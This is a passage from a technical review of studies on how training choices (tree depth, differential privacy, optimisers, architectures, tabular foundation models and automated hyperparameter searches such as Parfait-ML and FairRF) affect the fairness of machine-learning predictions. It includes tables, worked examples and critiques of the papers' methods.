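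Changing each group's share of the training data, by contrast, had little effect unless one group was almost absent. Borza and colleagues suggest that some groups are harder to learn about. In a simplified model with a single column, they show that if one group's outcomes are twice as noisy as another's, the noisier group needs four times as many rows for the two to have equal expected error. A more flexible model can also reduce the gap if the difficulty comes from a pattern too complicated for a simple model to fit.

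They also left the protected attributes out of the models' inputs, so shallow trees that split on sex first cannot fully explain the effect of depth. A shallow tree might still rely on a closely related column in much the same way.

In contrast, Valentim and colleagues found that random forests made less fair predictions than single trees on Adult data balanced by outcome. The choice of fairness measure may explain part of this difference. High incomes are about 20 percentage points less common among the women in Adult than among the men, so a model that predicted every income correctly would have an EOD of zero but an SPD of about −0.20. As models become more accurate, EOD should therefore approach zero while SPD approaches −0.20. Gohar and colleagues' ensembles fit this pattern, with EODs between −0.08 and −0.15 on Adult and SPDs between −0.17 and −0.20. Borza and colleagues used only measures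 on which a perfect model has no gap, while Valentim and colleagues' measures included SPD.

The forests' accuracy cannot fully explain their unfairness, because perfectly accurate predictions would be only as unfair as the data, and the forests' predictions tended to be less fair than the data they learned from. Findings about tree depth also may not apply to forests, because adding trees makes a forest's average prediction more stable without letting it fit more complicated patterns.

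### Training that protects privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by guaranteeing that adding or removing one person's record would change the probability of any result only slightly. The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which repeats four steps:

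1. Take a small batch of records and calculate each one's gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction that record pulls the model's weights.
2. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a set limit, the clipping norm, shrinks to that limit.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

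Clipping limits the influence of any one person, and the noise hides what remains. Both can harm a small group more. Suppose a batch holds data from 90 people in group A, each of whose examples pulls a weight down by 1, and 10 people in group B, each of whose examples pulls it up by 9. Under ordinary training the pulls cancel, and the weight stays at a compromise between the groups. With a clipping norm of 1, B's total pull falls from 90 to 10 while A's stays at 90, so the weight moves towards the value that suits A. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would be as large as B's clipped pull but only a ninth of A's.

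*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for some groups than for others. One of these studies showed that even a majority group can lose more accuracy if its gradients are larger. In 2023, another team suggested that this disparity arises mainly because researchers reuse hyperparameters that suit ordinary training, and that tuning them for the private model could avoid it.

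Demelius and colleagues tested this suggestion on six datasets. They tuned an ordinary neural network for accuracy and trained a private one with the same hyperparameters and the best clipping norm. They then tuned the private network separately, trying 384 configurations on the smaller datasets.

| Difference between groups in | Datasets where DP-SGD widened it | Where tuning removed the harm |
|---|---|---|
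| Accuracy | Adult, COMPAS, CelebA, MNIST | COMPAS |
| Rate of favourable predictions | Adult, ACSEmployment | Adult |
| False positive or false negative rate | Adult, ACSEmployment, CelebA | Adult |

Tuning raised the private models' accuracy on all six datasets but did not reliably remove the harm to fairness. On ACSEmployment, census data about who has a job, it improved none of the fairness measures. The success on COMPAS is less impressive because the untuned private model apparently predicted, in at least some runs, that nobody would reoffend.

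Tuning the private model is still better than reusing old hyperparameters. Among the more accurate private models, those with similar accuracy had similar gaps, whereas reused hyperparameters gave unpredictable gaps. But each configuration that a programmer tries on private data can leak a little more information.

The experiments also included a variant that scales down all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the long ones. In the example above, dividing every pull by 9 leaves 10 on each side, so the two sides still balance at the compromise, although the noise is as large as either group's pull. In practice, the variant rarely did harm, but it was not consistently fairer than ordinary DP-SGD.

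Some of the groups in these datasets are not social groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the groups are people with and without eyeglasses. In MNIST, they are handwritten 2s and 8s, with most of the 8s removed. These comparisons are useful for studying how clipping works but provide little evidence about discrimination.

### Optimisers, batch sizes and network architectures

Programmers who train a neural network also choose an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam, AdamW and Adagrad adjust it for each weight. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared all four on seven image datasets, and separately tried six batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. The table shows the accuracy difference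 between groups, in percentage points, for five of the datasets. The figures for HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images, are instead differences in AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Standard deviation across optimisers | Standard deviation across batch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.76 (SGD) | 7.89 (Adam) | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| UTKFace | 2.26 (Adam) | 3.59 (Adagrad) | 0.51 | 0.41 |
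| FairFace | 0.64 (AdamW) | 1.86 (SGD) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Facet | 4.23 (Adam) | 6.80 (AdamW) | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| HAM10000 | 3.40 (AdamW) | 5.27 (Adagrad) | 0.68 | 0.73 |

No optimiser has the smallest gap on every dataset. SGD has the smallest gap on CelebA but the largest on FairFace, while AdamW has the smallest on FairFace but the largest on Facet. Tan and colleagues advise programmers to tune the optimiser and its learning rate first, and to give batch size a low priority. The results clearly support this advice on CelebA and Facet. On UTKFace and FairFace, the optimiser and batch size matter about equally, and on HAM10000 batch size matters slightly more. Chance also has a large effect on HAM10000, where the gap had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 3.2 points across repeated runs with the same optimiser.

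In their benchmark, Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 configurations of each method on each dataset. Many algorithms designed to reduce bias did not reliably outperform well-tuned ordinary training, so papers that report large gains from such algorithms may have compared them with a poorly tuned baseline.

They also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images without training on the dataset. Larger models were not consistently fairer. The average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 points in the smallest LLaVA model to 7.3 in the largest, but fell from 10.5 in the smallest Gemma model to 3.2 in the largest. These models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size or of the training algorithm.

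Programmers also usually choose a network's architecture, meaning how its layers are built and connected, for accuracy. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, trained 29 architectures for face recognition on two sets of photographs with equal representation of men and women. They also varied the optimiser, learning rate and error function, for a total of 355 training runs.

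Each photograph's score is the number of pictures of other people that the network placed closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person. A score of zero is a correct match. The fairness measure is the difference between the average scores for men and women, so averages of 2 and 5 would give a disparity of 3. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, so picking the most accurate model is not a dependable way to get a fair one.

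Dooley and colleagues then searched for a better architecture. They started from the most accurate of the 29, replaced its repeating block with three operations that could each take nine forms (729 combinations), and used a program to search these combinations together with the optimiser, error function and learning rate. On the CelebA test photographs, the three architectures it found had error rates of 3% to 4%, and both their error and their disparity were lower than those of every existing network with an error below 10%. One existing network had a smaller disparity, but its error was 13%.

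They conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. The photographs were balanced between men and women, so unequal numbers cannot explain the differences between networks. But the best optimiser and error function varied between architectures, and some networks' results changed considerably between runs, so the evidence better supports attributing bias to the combination of architecture, optimiser and error function than to architecture alone.

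### Tabular foundation models, and whether any algorithm is fairer in general

For spreadsheets like the bank's, programmers can now avoid most of the tuning by using a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on a huge number of datasets, often artificial ones. The bank would give it the past borrowers' records along with a new application, and get a prediction without training anything. TabPFN is the best-known example.

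The artificial datasets come from simulated causes and effects, so TabPFN might rely less on the accidental correlations that make other models unfair. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this on four datasets and found that TabPFN was more accurate but only moderately and inconsistently fairer. In one test, they removed 70% of the people in certain subgroups, such as women who work long hours, from the training data. TabPFN or a fine-tuned version of it then had the smallest differences in error rates on data about heart patients and bank customers. On law school data a random forest did better (0.23 against 0.33), and on Adult all the models were about equally unfair. The other models had fixed settings, including a forest limited to 50 trees of depth five, so tuning them better might have narrowed TabPFN's lead in accuracy.

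*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that TabPFN generally gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than two other foundation models when all three used the same methods for reducing bias.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It uses 120 tasks built from US census data by combining five things to predict, three protected attributes and eight states. The table gives averages over all tasks, with absolute values for SPD and EOD.

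| Model | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.771 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.106 | 0.093 |

Kenfack and colleagues describe the two foundation models as the most accurate and the least fair. They are the least fair by SPD, but the random forest has the largest EOD, and all six EODs are within 0.007 of one another. The older algorithms ran with default settings, so tuning could change how they rank.

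On this evidence, no general-purpose algorithm is consistently fairer than the others. Each average EOD has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Kenfack and colleagues label this as variation between random seeds, but a figure that large for an average of 120 tasks more likely reflects differences between the tasks. If so, the task affects EOD far more than the algorithm does. The algorithm can still have a large effect on fairness in a particular program, as it did on the Titanic data, but a tester has to compare tuned algorithms on that program's data to find out.

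Kenfack and colleagues designed their own foundation model, FairTFM, for fairness by training it to predict outcomes while discarding information that would reveal the protected attribute. One version was as accurate as logistic regression (0.729 against 0.728) and had a lower average EOD (0.065 against 0.094). A stricter version reduced EOD to 0.025, but its accuracy fell to 0.688.

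## Automated searches of hyperparameter settings

Programmers usually tune hyperparameters for accuracy alone. They could also look for the configuration that treats groups most equally, but there are too many configurations to try them all. A random forest with 18 hyperparameters has about 387 million configurations even if each hyperparameter can take only three values. Researchers have therefore built tools that try a small share of the configurations and use the results to decide which to try next.

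*Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes Parfait-ML in the most detail. This tool searches for both fair and unfair configurations, because comparing them can show which hyperparameters cause the unfairness. Programmers could then avoid the harmful values, and a library's developers could warn against them.

### How Parfait-ML works

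Parfait-ML trains every model on 75% of the data and scores it on the other 25%, which the paper calls the validation set.

1. It trains a model with the default hyperparameters and records the accuracy, EOD and AOD.
2. It picks one of the configurations saved so far, favouring recent ones. If there are four, their chances from oldest to newest are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
3. It changes one randomly chosen hyperparameter, for example by raising the maximum tree depth by one.
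4. It trains a model with the new configuration and scores it.
5. It saves the configuration if no saved one beats it towards either extreme of fairness.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the time runs out, by default after four hours.
7. It sorts the saved configurations into two or three clusters with similar accuracy and bias.
8. It fits a decision tree, at most three questions deep, that predicts a configuration's cluster from its hyperparameters. The questions in this tree name the hyperparameters that separate fair models from unfair ones.

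For step 5, suppose Parfait-ML has saved two configurations with 85% accuracy, one with an EOD of 6% and one with an EOD of 20%. The tool discards a new configuration with 84% accuracy and an EOD of 10%, because it is less accurate than both and its EOD lies between theirs. At the same 84% accuracy, the tool would keep a configuration with an EOD of 3%, because it is fairer than both, or one with an EOD of 25%, because it is less fair than both. The results cover only configurations whose accuracy is at most one percentage point below the default's.

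Both fairness scores are absolute values, and AOD is the mean of the two absolute differences, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel.

### How far EOD can move

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested five training algorithms from scikit-learn on six tasks. Each task paired a dataset with a protected attribute: Adult and COMPAS with sex and with race, German Credit with sex, and Bank Marketing with age. They repeated each four-hour search ten times. The table shows the results for Adult by sex. The last column covers only models within one point of the highest accuracy that the search found for that algorithm.

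| Algorithm | Accuracy | EOD, all configurations | EOD, most accurate configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.6–81.1% | 0.1–23.0% | 0.1–23.0% |
| Random forest | 83.0–85.7% | 4.8–32.3% | 7.5–23.0% |
| Support vector machine | 65.6–81.3% | 0.0–29.5% | 0.0–17.7% |
| Decision tree | 79.2–84.9% | 0.2–50.2% | 5.5–18.1% |
| Discriminant analysis | 79.1–80.2% | 0.0–24.0% | 0.0–13.7% |

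Discriminant analysis assumes that the columns follow a bell curve within each outcome and predicts the outcome whose curve fits a person best.

The EOD of the random forests ranged from 4.8% to 32.3%, while their accuracy varied by only 2.7 points. Chance cannot explain a range this wide, because the validation set contains about 440 women with high incomes, which gives each EOD a standard error of about 2.5 points.

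The default forest's EOD of 5.4% was already close to the lowest value in the search, so a poor choice of hyperparameters could raise EOD more than a good choice could lower it. Some algorithms reached an EOD near zero on this task, but none did so with a model close to the forests' accuracy.

The paper's printed formula for the true positive rate mistakenly divides the number of qualified people the model approves by the size of the whole group, instead of by the number of qualified people in the group. With this formula, a perfect model would appear to have an EOD of 0.17 in the loan example, where half the men and a third of the women are qualified. The experiments cannot have used this formula, so the mistake seems to affect only the text. Only about 31% of the men in Adult have high incomes, so the formula could never produce an EOD above 0.31 by sex, but Parfait-ML found decision trees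 with an EOD of 0.502.

The COMPAS results are a more serious problem. Parfait-ML's models predict reoffending with up to 97.1% accuracy, while the tuned classifiers in the *FairRF* experiments reach 65% to 67%. One of the 28 columns in Parfait-ML's version of the data probably duplicates most of the information in the label. An obvious candidate is the column in ProPublica's file that records whether the defendant reoffended at any time, which is almost the same as reoffending within two years. A model can make accurate predictions from such a column almost alone, so its hyperparameters hardly matter. This would explain why EOD varied so little on COMPAS (by about 8 points at most, averaged over repeated runs), and it means that two of the six tasks reveal little about real predictions of reoffending.

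### The hyperparameters that Parfait-ML blames

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues ran each of three search strategies ten times on each of six tasks, producing 180 explanatory trees for each algorithm. They counted how many of these trees include each hyperparameter.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameter | What it sets | Trees that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | solver | Method of finding the weights | 175 |
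| | tol | How small an improvement ends training | 53 |
| | fit_intercept | Whether the model has a constant term | 50 |
| Random forest | max_features | Columns that each split may consider | 170 |
| | min_weight_fraction_leaf | Minimum leaf size, as a share of the data | 160 |
| Decision tree | Minimum leaf fraction | Minimum leaf size, as a share of the data | 114 |
| | max_features | Columns that each split may consider | 114 |
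| Discriminant analysis | tol | A numerical cut-off | 141 |
| Support vector machine | degree | Exponent of a polynomial | 53 |

The 180 trees come from only four datasets, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. They also describe associations, which may not be causal. Parfait-ML changes one hyperparameter at a time, so each new configuration keeps the rest of its predecessor's values, and a harmless value could appear harmful only because it spread along with a harmful one.

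For random forests, inheritance can't be the main explanation. Sixty of the 180 trees come from random searches, which choose each configuration independently of earlier ones. Even if all 120 other trees included both max_features and min_weight_fraction_leaf, at least 50 of these 60 would have to include the first and at least 40 the second. A direct test would be to change only one of these hyperparameters in an unfair forest and measure EOD again. Researchers retested the paper's findings on altered data in 2026.

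The leaf-size result fits the earlier argument that a large minimum forces small groups to share leaves with other people. If the minimum is 5% of the roughly 36,600 Adult training rows, every leaf must hold more than 1,800 people. The training rows include only about 1,300 high-income women, so no leaf could contain only them.

The effect of max_features is harder to interpret because the meaning of "auto" in scikit-learn depends on the type of forest. According to the paper, "auto" and "None" let each split consider every column, while "sqrt" and "log2" restrict it to a random few, which is three of Adult's 14 columns in both cases. The restricted forests had larger gaps. In scikit-learn 0.22, the version used in the experiments, "auto" means every column in a random forest that predicts numbers, but the same as "sqrt" in one that predicts classes. The experiments probably used the number-predicting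 forest and turned its outputs into yes-or-no answers. The paper cites the manual page for that forest, and the paper's explanatory tree separates "auto" from "sqrt", which would make little sense if the two were identical.

The standard random forest classifier uses "sqrt" by default, according to *FairRF*, so a programmer who keeps the defaults may already have the setting that Parfait-ML associates with larger gaps. The default forest in the experiments, which had a low EOD of 5.4%, was probably a different one.

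The solver result for logistic regression is also surprising because, with a given penalty, logistic regression has one best set of weights, and every solver that supports the penalty should approach it. If the choice of solver changes fairness, some solvers may have stopped too early. The accuracy of Parfait-ML's logistic regressions supports this suspicion. They reached at most 81.1% on Adult, compared with 84.6% for the one in the *FairRF* experiments, though different preprocessing could explain part of the difference. The paper's advice is to tune tol when using the solver "saga" and to include a constant term when using "newton-cg", but a programmer would do better to check first that training has finished.

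Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found no hyperparameter with a systematic effect on the fairness of support vector machines. Degree appears most often, but in fewer than a third of the trees. Its appearance is puzzling because the paper cites scikit-learn's linear support vector machine, which has no such option. For discriminant analysis, tol appears often, but the values associated with unfairness differ between tasks.

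### Random, mutation-based and coverage-guided search

Parfait-ML can search in three ways. Random search draws each new configuration from the allowed values. The steps above describe the mutation-based search, which the paper calls black-box search. Grey-box search also records which lines of the library's code each training run executes, and saves a sufficiently accurate configuration if its run executes a new combination of lines. Testers often use code coverage this way to find crashes, which tend to occur in code that earlier tests never reached.

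The three strategies found similar extremes for four of the five algorithms, but clearly different ones for decision trees. The table gives the distance in percentage points between the highest and lowest EOD that each strategy found for decision trees.

| Task | Random | Mutation | Mutation with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 40.6 | 52.7 | 55.4 |
| Adult, race | 30.1 | 47.1 | 41.7 |
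| German Credit, sex | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 6.9 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| COMPAS, sex | 5.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.9 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Random search did badly on the Adult dataset because it seldom found a decision tree that was accurate enough. With sex as the protected attribute, it produced 158 acceptable configurations on average, while mutation-based search produced 7,351. Small changes to a working configuration are probably more likely to preserve its accuracy than choosing a new one at random. The paper concludes that mutation-based search is more effective in general, but for the other algorithms a programmer could use random search, which is simpler.

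Guiding the search by code coverage made no significant difference. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest that this is because the unfairness does not come from mistakes in the library's code. A forest with a minimum leaf size of 10 and one with a minimum of 1,000 can execute the same lines, with only the number they compare against changed. Recording which lines are executed can also slow the search. On German Credit, coverage-guided search produced about 10,000 acceptable forests in four hours, while ordinary mutation produced about 39,000. The researchers add that a different way of measuring coverage might work better.

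The two main results tables contradict each other in places. For discriminant analysis, one table implies an EOD range of about 22 points on German Credit and 10 on Bank Marketing, and the other reverses these figures. The rows for the two tasks seem to have been swapped.

### Comparison with a method designed to reduce bias

A programmer can also repair a program by running Parfait-ML briefly and using the fairest configuration it finds. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues compared this with exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models, each time changing how heavily it penalises differences between groups. It then assigns each model a probability and uses these probabilities to pick a model at random for each prediction. Each method was given about six minutes. The comparison covers four algorithms on six tasks and leaves out discriminant analysis, which does not work with exponentiated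 gradient.

Exponentiated gradient significantly reduced EOD in 18 of the 24 cases but lowered accuracy in 11. Parfait-ML reduced EOD in 23 cases, raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in one. Each entry below gives accuracy and then EOD, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Model and data | Default | Exponentiated gradient | Parfait-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 80.5% / 9.7% | 80.5% / 0.8% | 80.2% / 0.1% |
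| Random forest, Adult | 84.0% / 5.4% | 79.0% / 5.4% | 84.0% / 5.0% |
| Logistic regression, German Credit | 74.4% / 17.1% | 74.5% / 25% | 75.2% / 0.6% |
| Random forest, German Credit | 74.0% / 11.6% | 70.4% / 8.3% | 78.1% / 0.1% |
| Decision tree, German Credit | 66.0% / 13.4% | 70.0% / 14.9% | 70.4% / 0.0% |

The comparison favours Parfait-ML, because the search and the reported scores seem to use the same validation set. Parfait-ML tries many configurations on this set and then reports the best score. Exponentiated gradient applies its fairness constraint only to the training data, which could be why it made logistic regression less fair on German Credit.

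The advantage is largest on small datasets. German Credit's validation set has 250 people, including about 50 women and 125 men who are good credit risks. If a model correctly classifies 90% of each of these two groups, its measured EOD has a standard error of about five points. If a search tried 1,000 configurations that all had a true EOD of 5%, and their errors were independent, about ten would score below 0.1% by luck. In practice the errors are related, because every model is tested on the same 250 people, but choosing the lowest score still favours lucky configurations as well as fair ones.

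The ten repetitions don't solve this problem. Most of the default models' scores have a margin of error of 0.0%, which suggests that every repetition used the same split of the data. The reported margins therefore reflect the randomness of the search but not how much the results might change with a different 250 people. A fair test would have used a third portion of the data that the search didn't use.

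Some of the winning configurations also look useless. In German Credit, 70% of the people are good risks, so a model that approves everyone is about 70% accurate and has an EOD of exactly zero. Parfait-ML's decision tree matches these figures, with 70.4% accuracy and an EOD of 0.0%. The default tree was only 66.0% accurate, so a model that approves everyone would meet the accuracy limit and even count as an improvement. In the four-hour searches, the most accurate decision trees reached 76.4%, and the lowest EOD among trees within one percentage point of that accuracy was 10.8%.

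This comparison also probably contains a copying mistake, because for Bank Marketing the default and exponentiated gradient results for random forests are identical to those for support vector machines, including the margins of error. The better evidence that tuning can repair unfairness comes from logistic regression on Adult, where the validation set is large and Parfait-ML lowered EOD from 9.7% to 0.1% with little loss of accuracy. But exponentiated gradient did almost as well there and, unlike Parfait-ML, didn't choose its model using the same people it was scored on.

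### The 2019 case study and Fairway

In *Software Engineering for Fairness*, Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues (2019) tuned hyperparameters for fairness with a search method called FLASH. They trained on 70% of the data, chose a configuration on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15%. After trying a few configurations, FLASH fits a small decision tree for each goal to predict the score from the hyperparameters. It then tries the configuration with the best predicted scores, adds the result to its data and refits the trees.

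The search aimed to raise recall (the true positive rate of all groups together) and lower the false positive rate, AOD and EOD. It tuned four hyperparameters for logistic regression and four for decision trees. The table shows the results for logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS. On German Credit, tuning changed none of logistic regression's four scores, whether the protected attribute was sex or age.

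| Data and attribute | EOD | AOD | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.49 → 0.05 | 0.31 → 0.03 | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.01 |
| Adult, race | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.42 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.01 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.34 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.28 → 0.31 |

After tuning by sex on Adult, the model found only 4% of the people with high incomes, a loss of recall that Chakraborty and colleagues describe as minor. The model treats men and women more equally because it finds so few high earners of either sex. Making recall one of the goals did not help, since a search for low AOD and EOD alone ended with the same recall. One possible cause is the hyperparameter C, which controls the penalty on large weights. A very strong penalty can make a model predict the more common outcome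 for almost everyone.

The clearest improvement was on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, where EOD fell from 0.34 to 0.23, recall stayed the same and the false positive rate rose by three points. The text nevertheless reports no improvement on COMPAS. Tuning did not improve the fairness of decision trees on Adult or COMPAS, but improved it slightly on German Credit.

A search can therefore select a useless model, even with a proper test set, if its goals allow one. A required minimum recall would have ruled out the Adult result. Parfait-ML's limit on accuracy offers less protection, because a model can be fairly accurate on Adult while identifying few high earners.

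Fairway, a later tool from the same research group, deletes some training rows before tuning. As Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues explain, Fairway trains one model on the privileged group and another on the unprivileged group, then uses both to predict each person's outcome. If the two predictions differ, Fairway treats that person's row as discriminatory and removes it. FLASH then tunes a model on the remaining rows. An improvement from Fairway could therefore come from either the deletion or the tuning.

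A comparison of Parfait-ML with Fairway on logistic regression and decision trees seems to have used only Fairway's tuning step, because the results list it as FLASH. Both tools had the same amount of time on each task, from 2.5 seconds to about two minutes. Parfait-ML did better in six cases and Fairway in two. One of Fairway's results on German Credit, with 70.4% accuracy and no gap on either measure, again looks like it came from a model that approves everyone. One of Parfait-ML's results, an AOD of 0.0% with an EOD of 5.6%, can't be right, because AOD as the paper defines it is always at least half of EOD.

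Fairway also depended on someone choosing the right hyperparameters to tune in advance. When Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues added three more to its search, the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS fell from 97.1% to 89.7% and EOD rose from 0.0% to 3.1%. They suggest using Parfait-ML's explanations to decide which hyperparameters Fairway should search.

### Predicting fairness without training the model

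Training models takes up most of a search's time. In *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict AOD directly from the hyperparameters, so that a programmer could reject an unfair configuration without training a model with it. They ran Parfait-ML for four hours on each of the same 30 combinations of algorithm and task and recorded every configuration and its AOD. They then trained four kinds of prediction model on 80% of these records and tested them on the rest.

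They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Averaging the predictions of many regression trees worked best, with an R² of at least 0.95 in 12 of the 30 combinations and above 0.8 in 22.

They also trained the predictor on configurations for one year's US census data and tested it on another year's. The table gives the regression trees' R².

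| Algorithm | Same data, six tasks | 2014 to 2015, sex / race | 2014 to 2018, sex / race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.71 to 0.96 | Negative / negative | Negative / negative |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.96 / negative |
| Random forest | 0.57 to 0.94 | Negative / 0.39 | Negative / negative |
| Support vector machine | 0.46 to 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.41 | Negative / 0.03 |
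| Discriminant analysis | 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.99 / negative |

The figures for the same data are probably too optimistic. Parfait-ML creates configurations by changing one hyperparameter at a time, so many test records have near-copies in the training records. If two forests differ only in a hyperparameter that has no effect, the predictor can repeat the AOD from the training record.

The predictions across years matter more for Parfait-ML's claim that some hyperparameters affect fairness systematically. The explanations are most convincing for random forests and decision trees, yet predictions for these algorithms mostly failed after a single year. This doesn't refute the claim, because R² could turn negative if every configuration's AOD rose by the same amount, even though the fairest configurations would still be the fairest. Robles Herrera and colleagues do not report whether the ranking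 of configurations stayed the same. Until someone checks this, a programmer who retrains a model every year should measure its fairness again each time.

The savings are also uncertain. To train the predictor, a programmer first needs many trained models for the same dataset, and by then the search has already found fair configurations. Reusing a predictor from year to year would save that work, but predictors carried over reliably only for logistic regression and discriminant analysis with sex as the protected attribute. The paper leaves the size of any savings to future research.

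### Searches that change more than hyperparameters

Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools choose the preprocessing steps, training algorithm and hyperparameters. Giang Nguyen, Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan adapted one such tool to repair unfair models by adding fairness to the goal of its search and narrowing the range of options. Searching all three kinds of setting may suit a programmer who only wants a fairer model, but if the repaired program differs from the original in its scaling, algorithm and tree depth at once, the programmer can't tell from the repair which of them caused the unfairness.

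NeuFair, a tool by Vishnu Dasu and colleagues, searches a trained neural network for a set of neurons whose removal makes its predictions fairer without making them much less accurate. It is based on dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The share of neurons that dropout switches off is a hyperparameter. NeuFair can repair a model when retraining is too expensive, but it provides no evidence about what that share should have been during training.

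*FairRF* searches for fair random forests by changing their hyperparameters and training data together. Each candidate has values for five hyperparameters, including the number of trees and the number of columns each split may consider, plus a percentage between 10% and 100%. FairRF reverses the protected attribute in that percentage of the training rows, relabeling men as women and vice versa, and leaves the test data unchanged. The search starts with 50 random candidates, combines and alters the best ones over 25 generations, and returns a set of models with different trade-offs between accuracy and SPD.

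Reversing 50% of the attribute's values leaves it with no information, so the effect is much like removing the column. Reversing 100% makes every man in the training data appear as a woman and every woman as a man. The model then applies what it learned about men to real women, and vice versa, which can reduce a gap by giving each group the other's advantage or disadvantage. In a lending program, this could amount to deliberately basing loan decisions on sex.

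The experiments used 20 splits and a separate test set. The table compares FairRF's average results with those of a random forest tuned in the usual way on unchanged data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Data | Accuracy: usual / FairRF | SPD: usual / FairRF | EOD: usual / FairRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.841 / 0.856 | 0.191 / 0.164 | 0.080 / 0.094 |
| COMPAS | 0.649 / 0.668 | 0.170 / 0.088 | 0.117 / 0.040 |
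| German Credit | 0.754 / 0.749 | 0.061 / 0.046 | 0.039 / 0.036 |

Both fairness measures improved substantially on COMPAS. On Adult, SPD improved but EOD got slightly worse, which can happen because the search optimises only accuracy and SPD. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from hyperparameters, since every candidate has at least 10% of its protected attributes reversed. A search with that percentage fixed at zero would isolate the effect of tuning.

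The paper also reports that FairRF has lower recall than the ordinary models and attributes this to a common trade-off for fairness, but the comparison is doubtful. The ordinary models' recall equals their accuracy to three decimal places in every row, which happens when recall is a weighted average over both outcomes. FairRF's recall differs from its accuracy, so the two sets of recall figures seem to use different averages.

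### Tuning the fairness methods themselves

Methods for reducing bias also have hyperparameters, and a poor default could make a good method look weak. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) checked this in their July 2026 benchmark, *Where to Intervene?*, for exponentiated gradient and for grid search reduction, a related method that tries a fixed list of penalties for unfairness. The benchmark trains models on differentially private synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a real dataset. Both methods kept accuracy close to that of a model without a fairness method, but exponentiated gradient reduced fairness gaps only moderately and grid search reduction hardly at all. Methods that adjust a finished model's predictions gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy or F1 in 79% of comparisons with these two methods.

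Angelozzi and Arcolezi then tried 25 configurations of each method. For exponentiated gradient they varied the maximum number of training rounds and the threshold for stopping. For grid search reduction they varied the number of penalties and their range. To choose the best configuration, they combined the two aims in a single score, where U is accuracy or F1 and m is the difference between groups:

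Score = √(½(1 − U)² + ½m²)

Lower scores are better. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an EOD of 0.10 scores 0.158, and reducing its EOD to zero would lower the score to 0.141. Tuning changed the results only slightly and did not alter the ranking of the three kinds of method.

This does not contradict the large effects that Parfait-ML found, because the two studies tuned different hyperparameters. More training rounds help exponentiated gradient only if it has not yet converged. The hyperparameter that limits the difference between groups would probably matter more, but the benchmark held it fixed. The benchmark also left the underlying models, XGBoost and random forests, at their default settings, so it did not test whether changing the tree depth or leaf size would make them fairer.

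## Repeated runs and full combinations of choices

Suppose the bank's programmer changes one step of the loan program and EOD moves from −0.20 to −0.15. The improvement could be due to chance and might not appear with another random split of the same data. It could also be real but disappear with a different encoder or training algorithm. Researchers check for chance by running the same program many times, and for dependence on other choices by running every combination of those choices.

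### What one split can show

Most of the standard error of 0.08 in the loan program's EOD comes from the women's true positive rate. That rate is 0.60, measured on only 50 qualified women, so its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07. If the programmer scored the old and new programs on separate samples of this size, the change in EOD would have a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice the apparent improvement of 0.05.

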